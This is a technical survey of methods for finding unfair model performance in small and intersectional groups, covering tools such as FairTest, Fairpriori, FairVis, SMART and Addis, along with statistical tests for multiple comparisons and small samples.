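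To check that FairTest works, researchers created about a million simulated users and planted disparities in ten groups. The tool reliably found strong disparities that affected only a few hundred people, and it reported none that the researchers had not planted. It often missed weak disparities in small groups. When the researchers used it to examine a model that predicts hospital visits, they found that its errors were concentrated among older people, especially those with certain existing conditions.

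### Fairness gerrymandering

A model can treat men and women equally, and black and white people equally, while treating black women very differently from everyone else. *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering* (Kearns, Neel and colleagues, 2017) gives an extreme example in which a population has equal numbers of black men, black women, white men and white women, and the model makes a positive prediction only for black men and white women.

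| Share with a positive prediction | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| White | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Both races | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A test of race alone or sex alone can miss differences between combinations of the two, including differences in error rates. For example, if the true outcome is decided by a coin flip, unrelated to race or sex, a model can have a false positive rate of 50% for every race and each sex, but 100% for black men and zero for black women. Kearns and colleagues call this fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favor one party.

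FairTest could find this pattern if race were the protected attribute and sex a contextual one, because dividing people by sex would reveal that race completely determines the prediction among men and among women. But a model could combine race, sex and disability so that race appears to make no difference until the tester divides people by both sex and disability. Dividing by either one alone would reveal no association between race and the prediction, so FairTest would stop before dividing by both.

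Kearns and colleagues propose checking every group that a simple rule can describe. A rule might combine values, as in "black and female and disabled", or add up several attributes with different weights and include everyone above a cutoff. The rules have to be simple because any imperfect model is unfair to some set of people, namely those it gets wrong. The audit uses only protected attributes and doesn't require the model's other inputs, which a company may keep secret.

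Instead of checking these groups one by one, the audit turns the search into a prediction problem. To look for unequal false positive rates, it works as follows:

1. Keep only the people for whom the outcome is false.
2. Train a second model to predict, from protected attributes alone, which of these people the tested model flags.
3. If the second model does better than guessing, the people it picks out form a group with an unusual false positive rate.

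In the example above, neither race nor sex alone helps the second model, but everyone who fits the rule "black and male" is flagged.

Kearns and colleagues proved that this search is as hard as a learning problem that, under standard assumptions, has no fast solution in the worst case. Hsu, Huang and Juba (2024) note in *Distribution-Specific Auditing for Subgroup Fairness* that most methods for correcting such disparities assume the audit problem can be solved, although nobody knows an efficient general algorithm for it. In practice, Kearns and colleagues use ordinary regression for the second model. It often finds a badly treated group but can miss the worst one, so an audit that finds nothing doesn't prove that every group is treated alike.

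The audit also gives little protection to small groups, because it weights each gap by group size, as Němeček and colleagues later did. The model fails only if the weighted gap exceeds a limit the tester sets. If the limit is 0.02 and a group's members without the outcome make up 2% of the population, the group can never cause a failure, even if the model wrongly flags all of those people. Kearns and colleagues defend the weighting by arguing that estimates for tiny groups are unreliable, but the audit therefore favors protected attributes without favoring the smallest groups they define.

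The experiment used records of 1,994 US communities. The model used 122 columns to predict which communities were in the top 30% for violent crime, and the audit could define groups using 18 columns related to race, such as the percentage of black residents. During each round of training, the audit searched for the worst-treated group, and the model was then adjusted to reduce that group's gap. The resulting models ranged from one with an error rate of about 12% and a weighted gap of 0.025 to one with an error rate of about 21% and no gap. A weighted gap of 0.025 could mean a 10-point difference in false positive rates for a group that contains a quarter of the population.

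An error rate of 21% is still lower than the 30% a model would get by predicting low crime everywhere. But the researchers took all their measurements on the training data, and their groups were made up of places, not people. They ran more detailed experiments on four datasets for a follow-up, *An Empirical Study of Rich Subgroup Fairness for Machine Learning* (2018). According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), later evidence shows that common methods for making models fair often equalize results for each attribute separately but leave substantial gaps between groups defined by combinations of attributes.

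### Fairpriori

The tool that Kearns and colleagues released returns a gap and a long list of ones and zeros that show who is in the affected group. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Fairpriori* that this output is hard to interpret. Their program, also called Fairpriori, describes groups in words, such as "black and male". Like DivExplorer, it searches for frequent combinations of values and calculates the error measure as it goes. A tester can steer the search by naming columns to ignore.

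By default, Fairpriori reports only groups that make up at least half of the data, so no minority can appear in the results. When Zhou and colleagues ran it on the COMPAS data with this setting, it returned only men (81% of the defendants), people aged 25 to 45 (57%) and black people (51%), and no combined groups such as black men. After they lowered the minimum to 25%, it reported that their model predicted a low risk of reoffending for 36% of black men, compared with 56% of all defendants.

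They then switched to precision. Since the positive prediction was "low risk", precision here is the share of people rated low risk who did not reoffend. It was 68% for black men and 77% overall. The low-risk label was therefore wrong more often for black men, which is an error in their favour. Zhou and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a higher chance that the model will label black men as likely reoffenders.

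The paper also defines its false positive measure as the share of positive predictions that are wrong, which is one minus precision, not the false positive rate. Confusing the two is a serious mistake in a tool for testing fairness, because the COMPAS dispute was largely about the difference between them.

On the COMPAS data, Fairpriori took 0.07 seconds to run a search that took 331 seconds with Themis. On 101,762 hospital records, with a minimum group size of 10% and up to three conditions, it took 29 seconds, while TestSGD, a 2022 tool that also describes groups by rules, took almost an hour. The audit by Kearns and colleagues was faster than Fairpriori on that most demanding setting, at 17 seconds against 27, but slower on most others.

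### FairVis

Someone who knows the setting may be a better judge of which groups matter than any default choice. *FAIRVIS* (Cabrera, Epperson and colleagues, 2019) presents an interactive display in which such a person picks columns or values, such as race and sex, and compares all the resulting groups on several error measures. In an illustration from the paper, a model's accuracy is between 67% and 72% for every group defined by one attribute but only 40% for one group defined by a combination of attributes.

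FairVis also suggests groups that the user may not have thought of. It sorts people into clusters with similar characteristics, without using the model's errors, and describes each cluster by the characteristics that most of its members share. It then lists the clusters from worst to best on a measure the user chooses. If the user finds a group with a high error rate, FairVis can show similar groups, which may reveal the attribute responsible. For example, if the error rate is high for older disabled women but normal for older disabled men, sex probably matters.

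Unlike Slice Finder's search, clustering can easily find groups that need many conditions to describe, and the user can rank them by any measure. But because clustering doesn't take the model's errors into account, a group for which the model performs poorly may be split across several clusters and never be suggested.

The display can also mislead a user about causes. A difference in base rates can by itself produce a larger gap in false positive rates, as in the earlier example of 1,200 people per group. Cabrera and colleagues describe someone who sees that the gap in false positive rates between black and white men is far larger than the gap in their base rates, and concludes that the model needs a closer look. A closer look may well be worthwhile, but this comparison is a poor way to decide.

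### Context-aware testing

Rauba and colleagues give the job of suggesting groups to a language model. They call their approach context-aware testing and define it as a procedure that takes some context c, a dataset D and a number m, and returns m slices worth testing:

π(c, D, m) = {S₁, …, Sₘ}

A statistical test then checks whether the model's average loss in each slice differs from its overall average loss. The context can be a description of the task or just the column names.

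Testing fewer slices makes it easier to confirm a real gap. A common way to limit false alarms is to divide the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests. Each of the 503 slices of student data counted earlier would then need a p-value below about 0.0001, while five hypotheses would each need one below 0.01. But the language model may leave out a group that the tested model fails.

Rauba and colleagues built a system called SMART that works in four steps. A language model proposes hypotheses about where the tested model will do badly, with a reason for each. The system turns each hypothesis into a filter that selects rows of the table, which the researchers call operationalization. It then tests each hypothesis on the selected rows and discards those the data don't support, which the researchers call self-falsification. Finally, it writes a report.

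### SMART on student records

For the Open University data, the prompt states the task, predicting which students will fail or withdraw, and lists the columns and their values. It asks the language model for five groups on which the prediction model will do worse than average "because of societal biases or other reasons", and specifies that the differences should be in the prediction model's performance, not in the students' results. The table summarizes the answers.

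| Students on whom the model will do worse | Main reason given | Filter |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled students | They may face extra difficulties and need support | Disability is "Y" |
| Students from poorer backgrounds | They may lack resources and support | Deprivation band is "0-30%" |
| Students with less earlier education | They may lack knowledge and skills | Below A level, or no formal qualifications |
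| Students who have attempted the course several times | They may have had difficulties before | More than one previous attempt |
| Students in certain regions | Schools and support may differ | North Region or Wales |

Most of these reasons explain why students might fail the course, not why the model would make more errors about them. Some answers add that the data may not record the difficulties or the support. This is a better reason, because the missing information could well cause more errors.

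The filter for poorer students produces an empty slice because it searches for the value "0-30%", while the column divides students into tenths, with values such as "0-10%" and "20-30%". SMART's repair step checks whether each filter matches any rows and, if not, prompts the language model for another.

This check can't catch a filter that matches the wrong people. The column spells its second band "10-20", without a percent sign, so a corrected filter that listed "0-10%", "10-20%" and "20-30%" would match plenty of students but leave out everyone in that band. Similarly, the filter for repeat students uses a column that counts previous attempts, so "more than one" leaves out students who are taking the course for the second time. A person who reads the filters could spot both mistakes, but the program would run without an error message.

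Rauba and colleagues use this exchange to show how the prompts work. They don't report the model's error rates for the five groups, so readers can't tell whether the model did worse on disabled or Welsh students.

### Cutoffs chosen to maximize the gap

In the student example, the language model chose the filters itself. In the full version of SMART, the language model usually names a column, such as age, and a decision tree then finds the cutoff that produces the largest difference in accuracy between the two sides, within limits on group size.

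This makes the multiple testing problem worse than it looks. If the program tests a hypothesis about age by trying 50 cutoffs and keeping the one with the largest gap, it has made 50 comparisons, but the report shows only one. As in the healthcare results described earlier, the tree also ignores the direction of the gap, so it may pick out patients on whom the model does unusually well.

In most of their experiments, Rauba and colleagues found slices in one part of the data and measured the gaps in another, so the first problem doesn't affect those results. Anyone who uses SMART needs to do the same.

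### How SMART compared with other tools

Rauba and colleagues compared SMART with five programs that use only the data, including Slice Finder, SliceLine and DivExplorer. SMART used GPT-4 as its language model unless they state otherwise.

| Experiment | SMART | SliceLine | DivExplorer | Slice Finder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slices reported in pure noise (maximum 20) | 0 | Not reported | 20 | 20 |
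| Planted failures missed, one group | 0% | 25% | 5% | Not reported |
| Planted failures missed, two groups | 5% | 50% | 40% | Not reported |
| Planted failures missed, three groups | 38% | 70% | 72% | Not reported |
| Accuracy gap for the top slice | 37 points | 26 points | 5 points | 1 point |
| Slices that involved age, out of 10 | 9.7 | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.5 |

In the noise experiment, the researchers generated random data in which loan default was unrelated to columns such as annual rainfall, music preference and favorite color, so any slice a program reported was a false alarm. SMART reported none in any of the 50 runs. But SMART first uses a language model to check whether the columns could plausibly be related to the outcome, and it tests nothing if they could not. This feasibility check prevents false alarms when the column names are a good guide, but it would also cause SMART to miss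 a real failure that nobody expected. DivExplorer's result means little because the program lists every slice above a minimum size, however small the gap.

A related experiment on five real datasets is more convincing. The researchers added meaningless columns and counted how often each program used them to define slices. The data-only programs used them often, and more often as more were added, while SMART kept avoiding them.

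To measure missed failures, researchers simulated criminal defendants described by gender, race, age, income and education. They replaced some of a model's predictions with random guesses for one, two or three of five groups and repeated this 20 times. SMART missed the fewest groups, but the test suited it because a language model asked where a prediction of reoffending might fail will readily name all five attributes. A harder test would plant failures in groups that few people would think of, such as defendants whose records came from one office.

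The accuracy gaps in the table come from data on British prostate cancer patients, with five runs for each program. SMART's decision tree chooses cutoffs to maximize almost exactly what this experiment measures, while SliceLine's score also rewards larger slices. Rauba and colleagues also tried a version of SMART without self-falsification, in which the language model set the cutoffs. Its top slice had a gap of 17 points, compared with 26 for SliceLine, the best program that used only data. SMART's lead therefore depended on using the data as well as the language model's ideas.

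The simpler version did better than the full one when the researchers switched from British to American patients. On average, 9.2 of its 10 slices differed significantly in accuracy from the average in the American data, compared with 8.9 for the full version and 6.8 for Slice Finder. Rauba and colleagues suggest that general knowledge may be more useful than fitted cutoffs when a model is used in a new country. The lead over the other programs is harder to interpret because some of them return fewer than ten slices.

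### The test for ethnic bias

A language model may have learned from its training data to predict problems for some ethnic groups and miss them for others. To check for this, Rauba and colleagues made a simulated model perform worse for a minority group, either white or black, and recorded which ethnicity appeared in SMART's top slice. When they replaced 5% of the affected group's predictions with random ones, SMART identified the right group 98% of the time for both ethnicities. When they replaced 1%, it identified the right group 78% of the time for both, and the other group in about 15% of runs.

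The equal results are reassuring because they suggest that SMART is no more likely to attribute the model's failures to one of these groups than to the other. But any language model will have learned about both groups, and they appear in the same column. The language model could also be biased by never proposing certain groups, such as speakers of a minority language, and this test can't detect that. Self-falsification can't fix such an omission, because it only removes hypotheses from the list.

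### Does SMART put important groups first?

The paper's appendix states that SMART "prioritizes meaningful data slices which are of societal importance", but none of the experiments measures whether it does. The researchers could have asked people affected by a model, or experts on discrimination, to rate each program's slices without knowing which program had produced them.

In the closest experiment, Rauba and colleagues told SMART in plain language that each of its top ten slices had to involve age. On average 9.7 did, and 9.5 also had an accuracy significantly different from the average in the test data. SliceLine averaged only 1.2, but the researchers gave the other programs no equivalent instruction, so any slices that involved age did so by chance. A tester could get the same result from DivExplorer by deleting every slice that doesn't involve age. The researchers also required a minimum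 slice size but adjusted only SMART's settings to match, although SliceLine and DivExplorer both let users set a minimum.

The experiment shows that SMART can follow an instruction about which groups to test, which is useful to someone who doesn't write code, but not that it can work out for itself which groups matter.

The hypotheses give mixed evidence. The prompt for the student data mentioned societal bias, and four of the five hypotheses were about disability, poverty, education or region. For the British prostate cancer data, nine of GPT-4's ten hypotheses were about the disease, other illnesses or treatment, and only one was about a protected attribute, age. This list is sensible for a doctor, and most of the columns were medical, but slices that are relevant to a task are not always socially important.

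GPT-4 also predicted that the model would do worse both on patients with high Gleason scores, which indicate aggressive cancer, and on patients with low ones. It predicted failures at the latest stage of the disease because the cancer might progress unpredictably, and at the earliest stage because there would be few symptoms. These explanations are weak evidence that the model would fail at one stage rather than the other, because GPT-4 gave a plausible-sounding reason for each.

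The list can also change between runs. In another run on the student data, GPT-4's five hypotheses left out education and region but included age and a column called "test", which isn't explained in the description of the data. Four smaller or openly available language models proposed 40% to 80% of GPT-4's hypotheses, depending on the model and the dataset.

SMART ranks its hypotheses by p-value, which doesn't measure social importance and favors large groups. Suppose a model's error rate is 10% overall, 13% for a group of 5,000 men and 25% for a group of 100 disabled people. The gap from the overall rate is five times as large for the disabled people, but the p-value is smaller for the men, so SMART would list the men first.

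### What the reports say

A sample report on prostate cancer patients shows the same problem. It marks as "supported" the hypothesis that the model is less accurate for patients with a low level of prostate-specific antigen, a protein doctors measure to detect the disease. The difference in accuracy was about one percentage point, which few doctors would act on. It was statistically significant because the slice contained 7,749 patients, nearly half of the data.

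The summary at the end of the report, which a language model wrote, contradicts the report's tables. According to the summary, the prediction model does worse on patients with more than two other illnesses and on those with a high Gleason score. In the tables, accuracy for the first group was the same as for other patients. Accuracy for the second group was 10% higher than average in relative terms, though the group had only 94 patients and the difference was not significant.

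### Column names and other limits

SMART depends on meaningful column names. When Rauba and colleagues replaced them with labels such as "feature_4", the language model could only guess what the columns recorded, suggesting for instance that the prediction model might do badly if a given column recorded gender. SMART then found slices with smaller gaps in both of the cancer datasets they tried. They argue that almost all tables have meaningful column names, and that a human tester would need them too. That seems fair, and testers whose company uses coded names can usually supply a list of their meanings.

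Rauba and colleagues accept that SMART can't guarantee unbiased hypotheses. They recommend that someone who knows the field read the reports and decide whether to add or remove tests. This review is possible because SMART prints its reasons and filters, and the mistakes in the student example show why it is needed.

The experiments used GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now far behind the best language models. A current model would probably write fewer invalid filters and might propose better hypotheses. But it would not remove the fitted cutoffs or the ranking by p-value, which are part of SMART's design.

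Generating 100 hypotheses cost less than 50 cents even with GPT-4, so a tester can run the first step many times and combine the lists. It would still be unwise to rely on the language model to include a group that has to be tested. A university that needs to know how well a prediction model works for disabled students can add that group by hand and use the language model to look for groups the university has overlooked.

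## Telling a real gap from chance, especially in small and combined groups

Suppose a model makes 10 errors on a group of 50 people. The measured error rate is 20%, but another 50 people from the same group would probably give a different figure. A confidence interval shows how far off the measurement could be. The simplest version extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured rate. Here the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 50) = 5.7 percentage points, so the interval runs from 9% to 31%. The Wilson method, which is more accurate for small samples, gives 11% to 33%. Both are 95% intervals, meaning the methods are designed to capture the true rate in about 95% of samples.

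If the error rate for everyone else is 10%, the interval suggests that the model does worse for this group, but the gap could be anywhere from 1 to 23 percentage points. If the group had 500 people and the same error rate, the interval would run from 17% to 24%. With 5,000 people, it would run from 19% to 21%. Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many people.

### How many people a test needs

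The power of a test is the probability that it detects a gap that really exists. To compare error rates p₁ and p₂ at the 5% significance level with 80% power, a tester needs roughly this many people in each group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a gap between error rates of 15% and 10%, where the model makes 50% more errors for one group than for the other, takes about 680 people per group. A test of that size would still miss the gap one time in five. Detecting a gap half as large, 12.5% against 10%, would take about 2,500 people per group.

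A large sample from one group can't make up for a small sample from the other. With 10,000 people in one group and 100 in the other, the test would detect the gap between 10% and 15% only about a third of the time. Some measures also need more people than others. False negative rates are calculated only from people who have the outcome, so if 20% of each group have it, the test needs 3,400 people per group to include 680 who do.

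### Testing many groups at once

If a tester runs 20 independent tests at the 5% level and no gap is real, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. Tests of overlapping slices are not independent, which changes this figure. An automated search also usually tests far more than 20 slices.

One remedy is to control the family-wise error rate, the chance of making any false alarm. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing the 5% threshold by the number of tests, as described earlier, so each of 20 tests needs a p-value below 0.25%. A less strict remedy is to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported gaps that are false. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure does this by sorting the p-values and comparing each with a different threshold. Suppose a tester checks ten slices and the five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.012, 0.018 and 0.030.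 Bonferroni compares each with 0.005 and reports two slices. Benjamini–Hochberg compares the smallest with 0.005, the next with 0.010, the next with 0.015 and so on. It reports every slice up to the last one that passes, which here gives four slices. Slice Finder's alpha-investing is designed for a similar purpose.

Either correction makes real gaps harder to detect, most of all in small groups. The table shows the chance of detecting the gap when two groups of equal size have error rates of 15% and 10%.

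| People per group | No correction | Bonferroni for 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 33% | 7% |
| 680 | 80% | 41% |
| 5,000 | Nearly 100% | Nearly 100% |

The correction hardly matters for the large groups, because their p-values fall far below either threshold. For the small groups, it removes most of the already poor chance of detecting a real gap. Testing fewer slices helps, as the SMART paper argues. A tester can also divide the permitted 5% error unequally. For example, three groups chosen in advance because their treatment matters most, such as disabled people, could share half of it, leaving the other half for any other groups the search turns up. The family-wise error rate would still be at most 5%.

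### Fresh data and decoys

A slice picked for its bad results usually looks worse than it is, as with FreaAI's age ranges. Measuring the gap in fresh data, as FairTest does, corrects for this, but splitting the data leaves fewer people for each step, which is again a bigger problem for small groups. If a test set includes 100 disabled people, an even split leaves 50 for the search and 50 for the check, the same number as in the group at the start of this section.

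Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, combine fresh data with a way of estimating how large a gap chance can produce. Their procedure, JANUS, works as follows:

1. Fix a list of yes-or-no properties before looking at the errors, and divide the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set.
2. For each property, subtract the error rate of cases without it from the error rate of cases with it.
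3. Make decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the discovery cases. A decoy has the same group sizes as the real property but no meaning.
4. Find the lowest threshold at which chance would account for at most 10% of the real properties that pass, judging by how many decoys pass.
5. Report a property only if the gap in the holdout set has the same direction and is at least 10 points.

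Suppose 6 of 10 real properties and 8 of 200 decoys pass a threshold. Since 4% of decoys pass, we would expect about 0.4 of the 10 real properties to pass by chance. That is about 7% of the six that passed, so the threshold is acceptable.

The researchers compared a language model's errors across kinds of questions, but a tester could compare groups of people in the same way, using a column such as disability. They first gave Claude Haiku 4.5 160 questions that required it to look up codes in linked tables, and deliberately made some harder by adding lookups. The error rate was 65% for the long chains of lookups and 7.5% for the short ones, and JANUS confirmed this pattern and five others. On samples from two public benchmarks, JANUS confirmed nothing, although SliceLine found slices with error rates of 55% to 93%. In a separate analysis of one benchmark, only one property had a gap that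 stood out from the decoys, and that gap shrank from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set.

JANUS has no clear advantage over older methods. Benjamini–Hochberg, followed by the same holdout check, confirmed the same six patterns. When the researchers shuffled the errors so that no pattern was real, JANUS still confirmed at least one in 8.5% of runs that imitated one of the benchmarks, compared with 1.4% for Benjamini–Hochberg. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 cut JANUS's rate by more than half. The audits were also too small to detect moderate gaps reliably. In simulations with the same numbers of questions, 115 to 160, JANUS found a real 15-point gap less than 10% of the time, and had an 80% chance of finding a gap only when it was roughly 36 to 47 points. Repantis and colleagues warn that their empty results on the benchmarks don't rule out real differences.

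### Bounds that hold for every group

A test can aim to show that a group has a gap, or that it doesn't have a large one. Cherian and Candès (2023), in *Statistical Inference for Fairness Auditing*, call the first task flagging and the second certifying. They consider a false certificate more harmful than a false flag, so they control the family-wise error rate when certifying and the false discovery rate when flagging.

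For certification, they calculate a margin of error for every group such that, in large samples, all the bounds are correct at once with 95% probability. They find the margins by resampling, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw a new test set of the same size from the original one, with replacement, so that some people appear twice and others not at all.
2. Recalculate each group's gap and see how far it has moved.
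3. Scale each movement according to the size of the group, and record the largest.
4. Repeat this several hundred times and find the value that 95% of the largest movements stay below.
5. Convert that value back into a margin for each group.

Because the same resampled people enter every overlapping group, the method accounts for the overlap, which Bonferroni ignores.

The scaling in step 3 determines how useful the bounds are for minorities. Without it, the smallest groups would always produce the largest movements, and every group would get the very wide margin those groups need. Cherian and Candès first tried a scaling that left usable bounds only for the largest groups. In their improved version, the margin shrinks with the square root of the group's size, as in an ordinary confidence interval, but only for groups above a minimum share of the test set, which they set at 1%. Halving a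 group's size widens its margin by about 40% above that share and quadruples it below. In one simulation with 1,600 cases, the improved bounds certified 74% of the groups that should have been certified, compared with 38% for the first version. Bounds that should have held 90% of the time held in 81% to 89% of the simulations, so the 90% guarantee is only approximate in small test sets.

To flag groups, the tester chooses a tolerance and tests whether each group's gap exceeds it. In the COMPAS data, Cherian and Candès looked for groups defined by race, sex and age whose false positive rate was more than 5 points above average, and limited the expected share of false flags to 10%. They flagged nearly every group of defendants under 25, and found that the disparity among black defendants was mainly due to the younger ones. They also examined precision, the measure that COMPAS's maker preferred,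 and found with 90% confidence that it was at least 1.87 points higher for black defendants than for white ones. Precision was markedly below average for women, women under 25 and white women under 25.

The tolerance keeps the test from flagging trivial gaps in large groups. With a 5-point tolerance, for example, the test would not flag SMART's one-point difference among prostate patients. *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) likewise separates gaps that a test can detect from gaps that are unacceptable in practice. Someone still has to decide what is acceptable. A tolerance also makes small groups harder to flag, since the gap must exceed 5 points by more than chance could explain.

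### Different methods for large and small groups

The usual formula for a confidence interval fails in very small groups, so *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) uses one method for large groups and another for small ones. The paper mainly covers gaps in the share of people who get a favorable prediction, but the same mathematics works for error rates.

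Their procedure takes four counts: the people inside and outside the group who did and did not get the favorable prediction. If all four are at least 30, it uses a normal approximation, like the first interval in this section. If any is smaller, it uses Bayesian statistics, which update an initial assumption about the likely rates, called a prior, with the data. The default prior treats all combinations of rates as equally plausible, which in effect adds one imaginary person to each count. The program then draws thousands of plausible sets of rates, calculates the gap in each, and reports the range of the middle 95% of gaps. If that range excludes zero, it reports a disparity.

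The researchers compared the two methods on census data, using a model that predicts who has a high income. Gaps are in percentage points, and a negative gap means the model predicts high income less often for the group than for other people.

| Group | People | Normal approximation | Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Girls under 18, race recorded as "other" | 2 | −20.4 to −19.2 | −19.0 to 48.8 |
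| Asian or Pacific Islander men over 65 | 12 | −27.1 to 4.1 | −17.6 to 17.6 |
| White women over 65 | 210 | −18.2 to −12.3 | −17.4 to −11.5 |
| Black people | 1,522 | −13.0 to −9.7 | −12.7 to −9.7 |

In the first row, the model predicted a low income for both girls, so their measured rate is zero. The usual formula wrongly calculates no uncertainty for a rate of zero, so its estimate looks very precise despite coming from two people. Resampling those two people, a common alternative, gives the same false precision. The Bayesian interval is suitably wide, but the two imaginary members count as much as the two real ones, so it lies mostly above zero even though neither girl got the favorable prediction. With one prior based on the training data, the interval ran from −24.0 to 1.4. For the two larger groups, the choice of prior made almost no difference.

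Some groups are too small for any result to count as evidence. If 30% of all people get an unfavorable prediction, at least 6 people in a group of 10 must get one before the test reports a disadvantage. If 90% of all people get one, the test can't report a disadvantage in a group of fewer than 35, even if everyone in the group gets one. In a 2026 thesis, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara calls the smallest gap that a test can detect in a group of a given size the "resolution limit".

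Ferrara and colleagues compared their test with the common practice of flagging any gap above a fixed 10 points. They randomly split the COMPAS data into training and test sets 20 times. For one small group, the fixed rule flagged a violation in about half of the splits, while their test found no proven disparity in any of the 20. In a large group from the census data, their test found gaps that the fixed rule did not flag. Their test checks one group at a time, so anyone who runs it on many groups still has to correct for the number of tests.

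### The significant-excess measure and SAFER

A yes-or-no test result doesn't show how serious a gap is. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) proposes a measure called significant excess, the distance from zero to the nearest end of a gap's confidence interval. If a group's gap is 12 points and the interval runs from 4 to 20, the excess is 4. If the interval for the same gap runs from −3 to 27, the excess is zero because the interval includes zero. The average excess over all groups gives a score for the model.

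The paper also uses this idea in training. Developers often add a penalty to a model's training objective to reduce gaps between groups. An ordinary penalty also applies to gaps that arose by chance, and reducing those gaps can make the model less accurate. The paper's method, SAFER, mostly ignores gaps too small to distinguish from chance. It recalculates the cutoff for which gaps are too small between training steps but holds it fixed within each one, so a step can lower the penalty only by narrowing a gap, not by making the estimate of the gap less certain.

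The clearest result comes from 1,000 German credit records divided into about 31 groups, where an ordinary model had almost no statistically significant gaps. With SAFER, the log loss stayed at about 0.53 even under a strong penalty. Without the cutoff, it rose to 0.69, so reducing gaps that may not have existed left the model no better than a fifty-fifty guess. On census data, the best SAFER model that at least halved the significant excess had a log loss of 0.383, compared with 0.411 for a penalty on all gaps. That comparison favors SAFER because SAFER was built to reduce significant excess.

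Both the score and the training method put small groups at a disadvantage. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* acknowledges that a real gap in a small group can remain uncertified, in which case SAFER doesn't apply the correction that would reduce it. A developer could also improve the score by testing on fewer people, because this widens the intervals and makes them more likely to contain zero. *The Intersectionality Problem for Algorithmic Fairness* (2024) recommends measures that encourage developers to gather data, and reports an experiment in which measures built on hypothesis tests did so. Scoring the worst gap within the interval is one simple way to create that incentive, because a developer then needs more data to show that the gap is small.

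### When two disadvantages add up

A combined group can do badly because each attribute brings its own disadvantage, because the combination itself has an effect, called an interaction, or both. In the earlier example of fairness gerrymandering, race and sex had no effect separately, so the whole gap was an interaction. In the earlier example of disabled people in Wales, the error rate was 16 points above average, while the gaps for disability and for Wales were 6 and 2 points. If the two effects had simply added, the combined gap would have been 8 points, so the other 8 points are an interaction.

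Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026) argue in *LLM GerryMandering* that many audits of language models mistake the sum of two separate effects for intersectional bias. These audits report intersectional bias if a combined group's ratings are further from a reference point than either attribute alone would move them. In the paper's example, a language model rates the anxiety and depression of imaginary people. Compared with a Hindu man, being a woman adds 3 points of anxiety and being Muslim adds 4 points of depression. Anxiety and depression are separate axes, so the two effects together put a Muslim woman √(3² + 4²) = 5 points from the Hindu man. Because 5 is more than 3 or 4, the audits would report intersectional bias, even though being both Muslim and a woman has no effect beyond the two separate ones.

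If two effects are equal in size and the angle between them is less than 120 degrees, the rule is satisfied even without an interaction. The rule can also miss real interactions. If one attribute raises anxiety and the other lowers it, the two effects nearly cancel, and the combined group stays close to the reference point even if the combination has an effect of its own.

Rahul and colleagues replace the usual rule with a test they call Addis. It first fits a regression with a separate effect for each value of each attribute and no effects for combinations:

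predicted answers = constant + gender effect + age effect + orientation effect + class effect + religion effect + caste effect

For each pair of values, such as "transgender" and "queer", the program averages the differences between actual and predicted answers. The length of that average across all the scales measures the interaction. Including all six attributes prevents a false result when, for example, a group happens to include an unusual number of poor people.

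The test also needs an estimate of how large an interaction can arise by chance. The usual method shuffles the identities among the imaginary people, which removes the effects of single attributes as well as the interactions. A real group can then stand out because of a single attribute, even if there is no interaction. Addis instead keeps each person's predicted answers, randomly reverses the sign of the remaining difference, and repeats the analysis. This preserves the effects of single attributes but cancels the interactions. After 2,000 repetitions, the program flags a pair only if its score, adjusted for group size, exceeds the highest score of any pair in 95% of the repetitions. This is meant to limit the family-wise error rate, the chance of falsely flagging at least one pair, to 5%.

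The researchers tested the methods on simulated data with 738 pairs. They counted false flags in datasets without interactions, then added interactions and counted how many each method found.

| | Usual rule, identities shuffled | Usual rule, separate effects kept | Addis |
|---|---|---|---|
| False flags per dataset | 66.1 | 0.03 | 0.09 |
| Planted interactions found | 48% | 32% | 84% |
| Share of flags that were correct | 6% | 99% | 99% |

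Keeping the separate effects almost eliminates the false flags, but the usual rule still misses two-thirds of the interactions because it measures the wrong distance. Addis found only 53% of the interactions that affected a single question. A method that tests each question separately found 97%, but about half of its flags were wrong. When the researchers rounded the simulated answers to whole numbers, as on a real questionnaire, Addis made a false flag in 20% of datasets instead of the intended 5%. The other published methods they tried did so in at least 73%.

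### The audit of 13 open models

To test real models, the researchers wrote 10,000 descriptions of imaginary Indian people who varied in gender identity, age, sexual orientation, class, religion and caste. They asked 13 open language models 82 questionnaire questions about each person's personality, empathy, anxiety and depression. This audit measures differences in how the models portray people, not error rates, because questions about imaginary people have no correct answers.

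Addis flagged an average of 22 of the 738 pairs per model, or 3.0%. The usual rule with shuffled identities flagged 52, or 7.1%, and both methods flagged only about nine of the same pairs per model. In every model, the largest interactions were between gender identity and sexual orientation, but they were small in practical terms. A typical model gave a queer transgender person an anxiety score 0.28 points lower, on a scale from 0 to 21, than the separate effects of the two labels would predict. That drop weakened or disappeared in most models when the researchers reworded the questions. Only about half of all flagged pairs were flagged again in a new sample of people, although the strongest ones nearly always were.

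A test can miss gaps in small groups, as the results for caste show. Addis found little for caste, and it didn't test 47 combinations of caste and class because each had fewer than 50 people. The researchers then wrote four versions of the same description, changing only Brahmin to Dalit, rich to poor, or both. They found that caste and class interacted in 12 of the 13 models, about as strongly as gender identity and orientation did. This method suits language models because they can answer questions about invented people. It is harder to use for error rates, because nobody knows whether a real borrower would have repaid a loan if they had belonged to another caste.

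### Unproven gaps and additive harms

Without strict tests, a search of hundreds of slices produces a long list of false problems, and developers may damage a model while trying to fix them. But the 5% level only limits false alarms, so tests can still miss real gaps. In the earlier table, a test on a group of 200 has a 93% chance of missing a 5-point gap after correction for 20 tests. If developers treat every nonsignificant result as a pass, nearly all the harm from this uncertainty falls on members of small groups.

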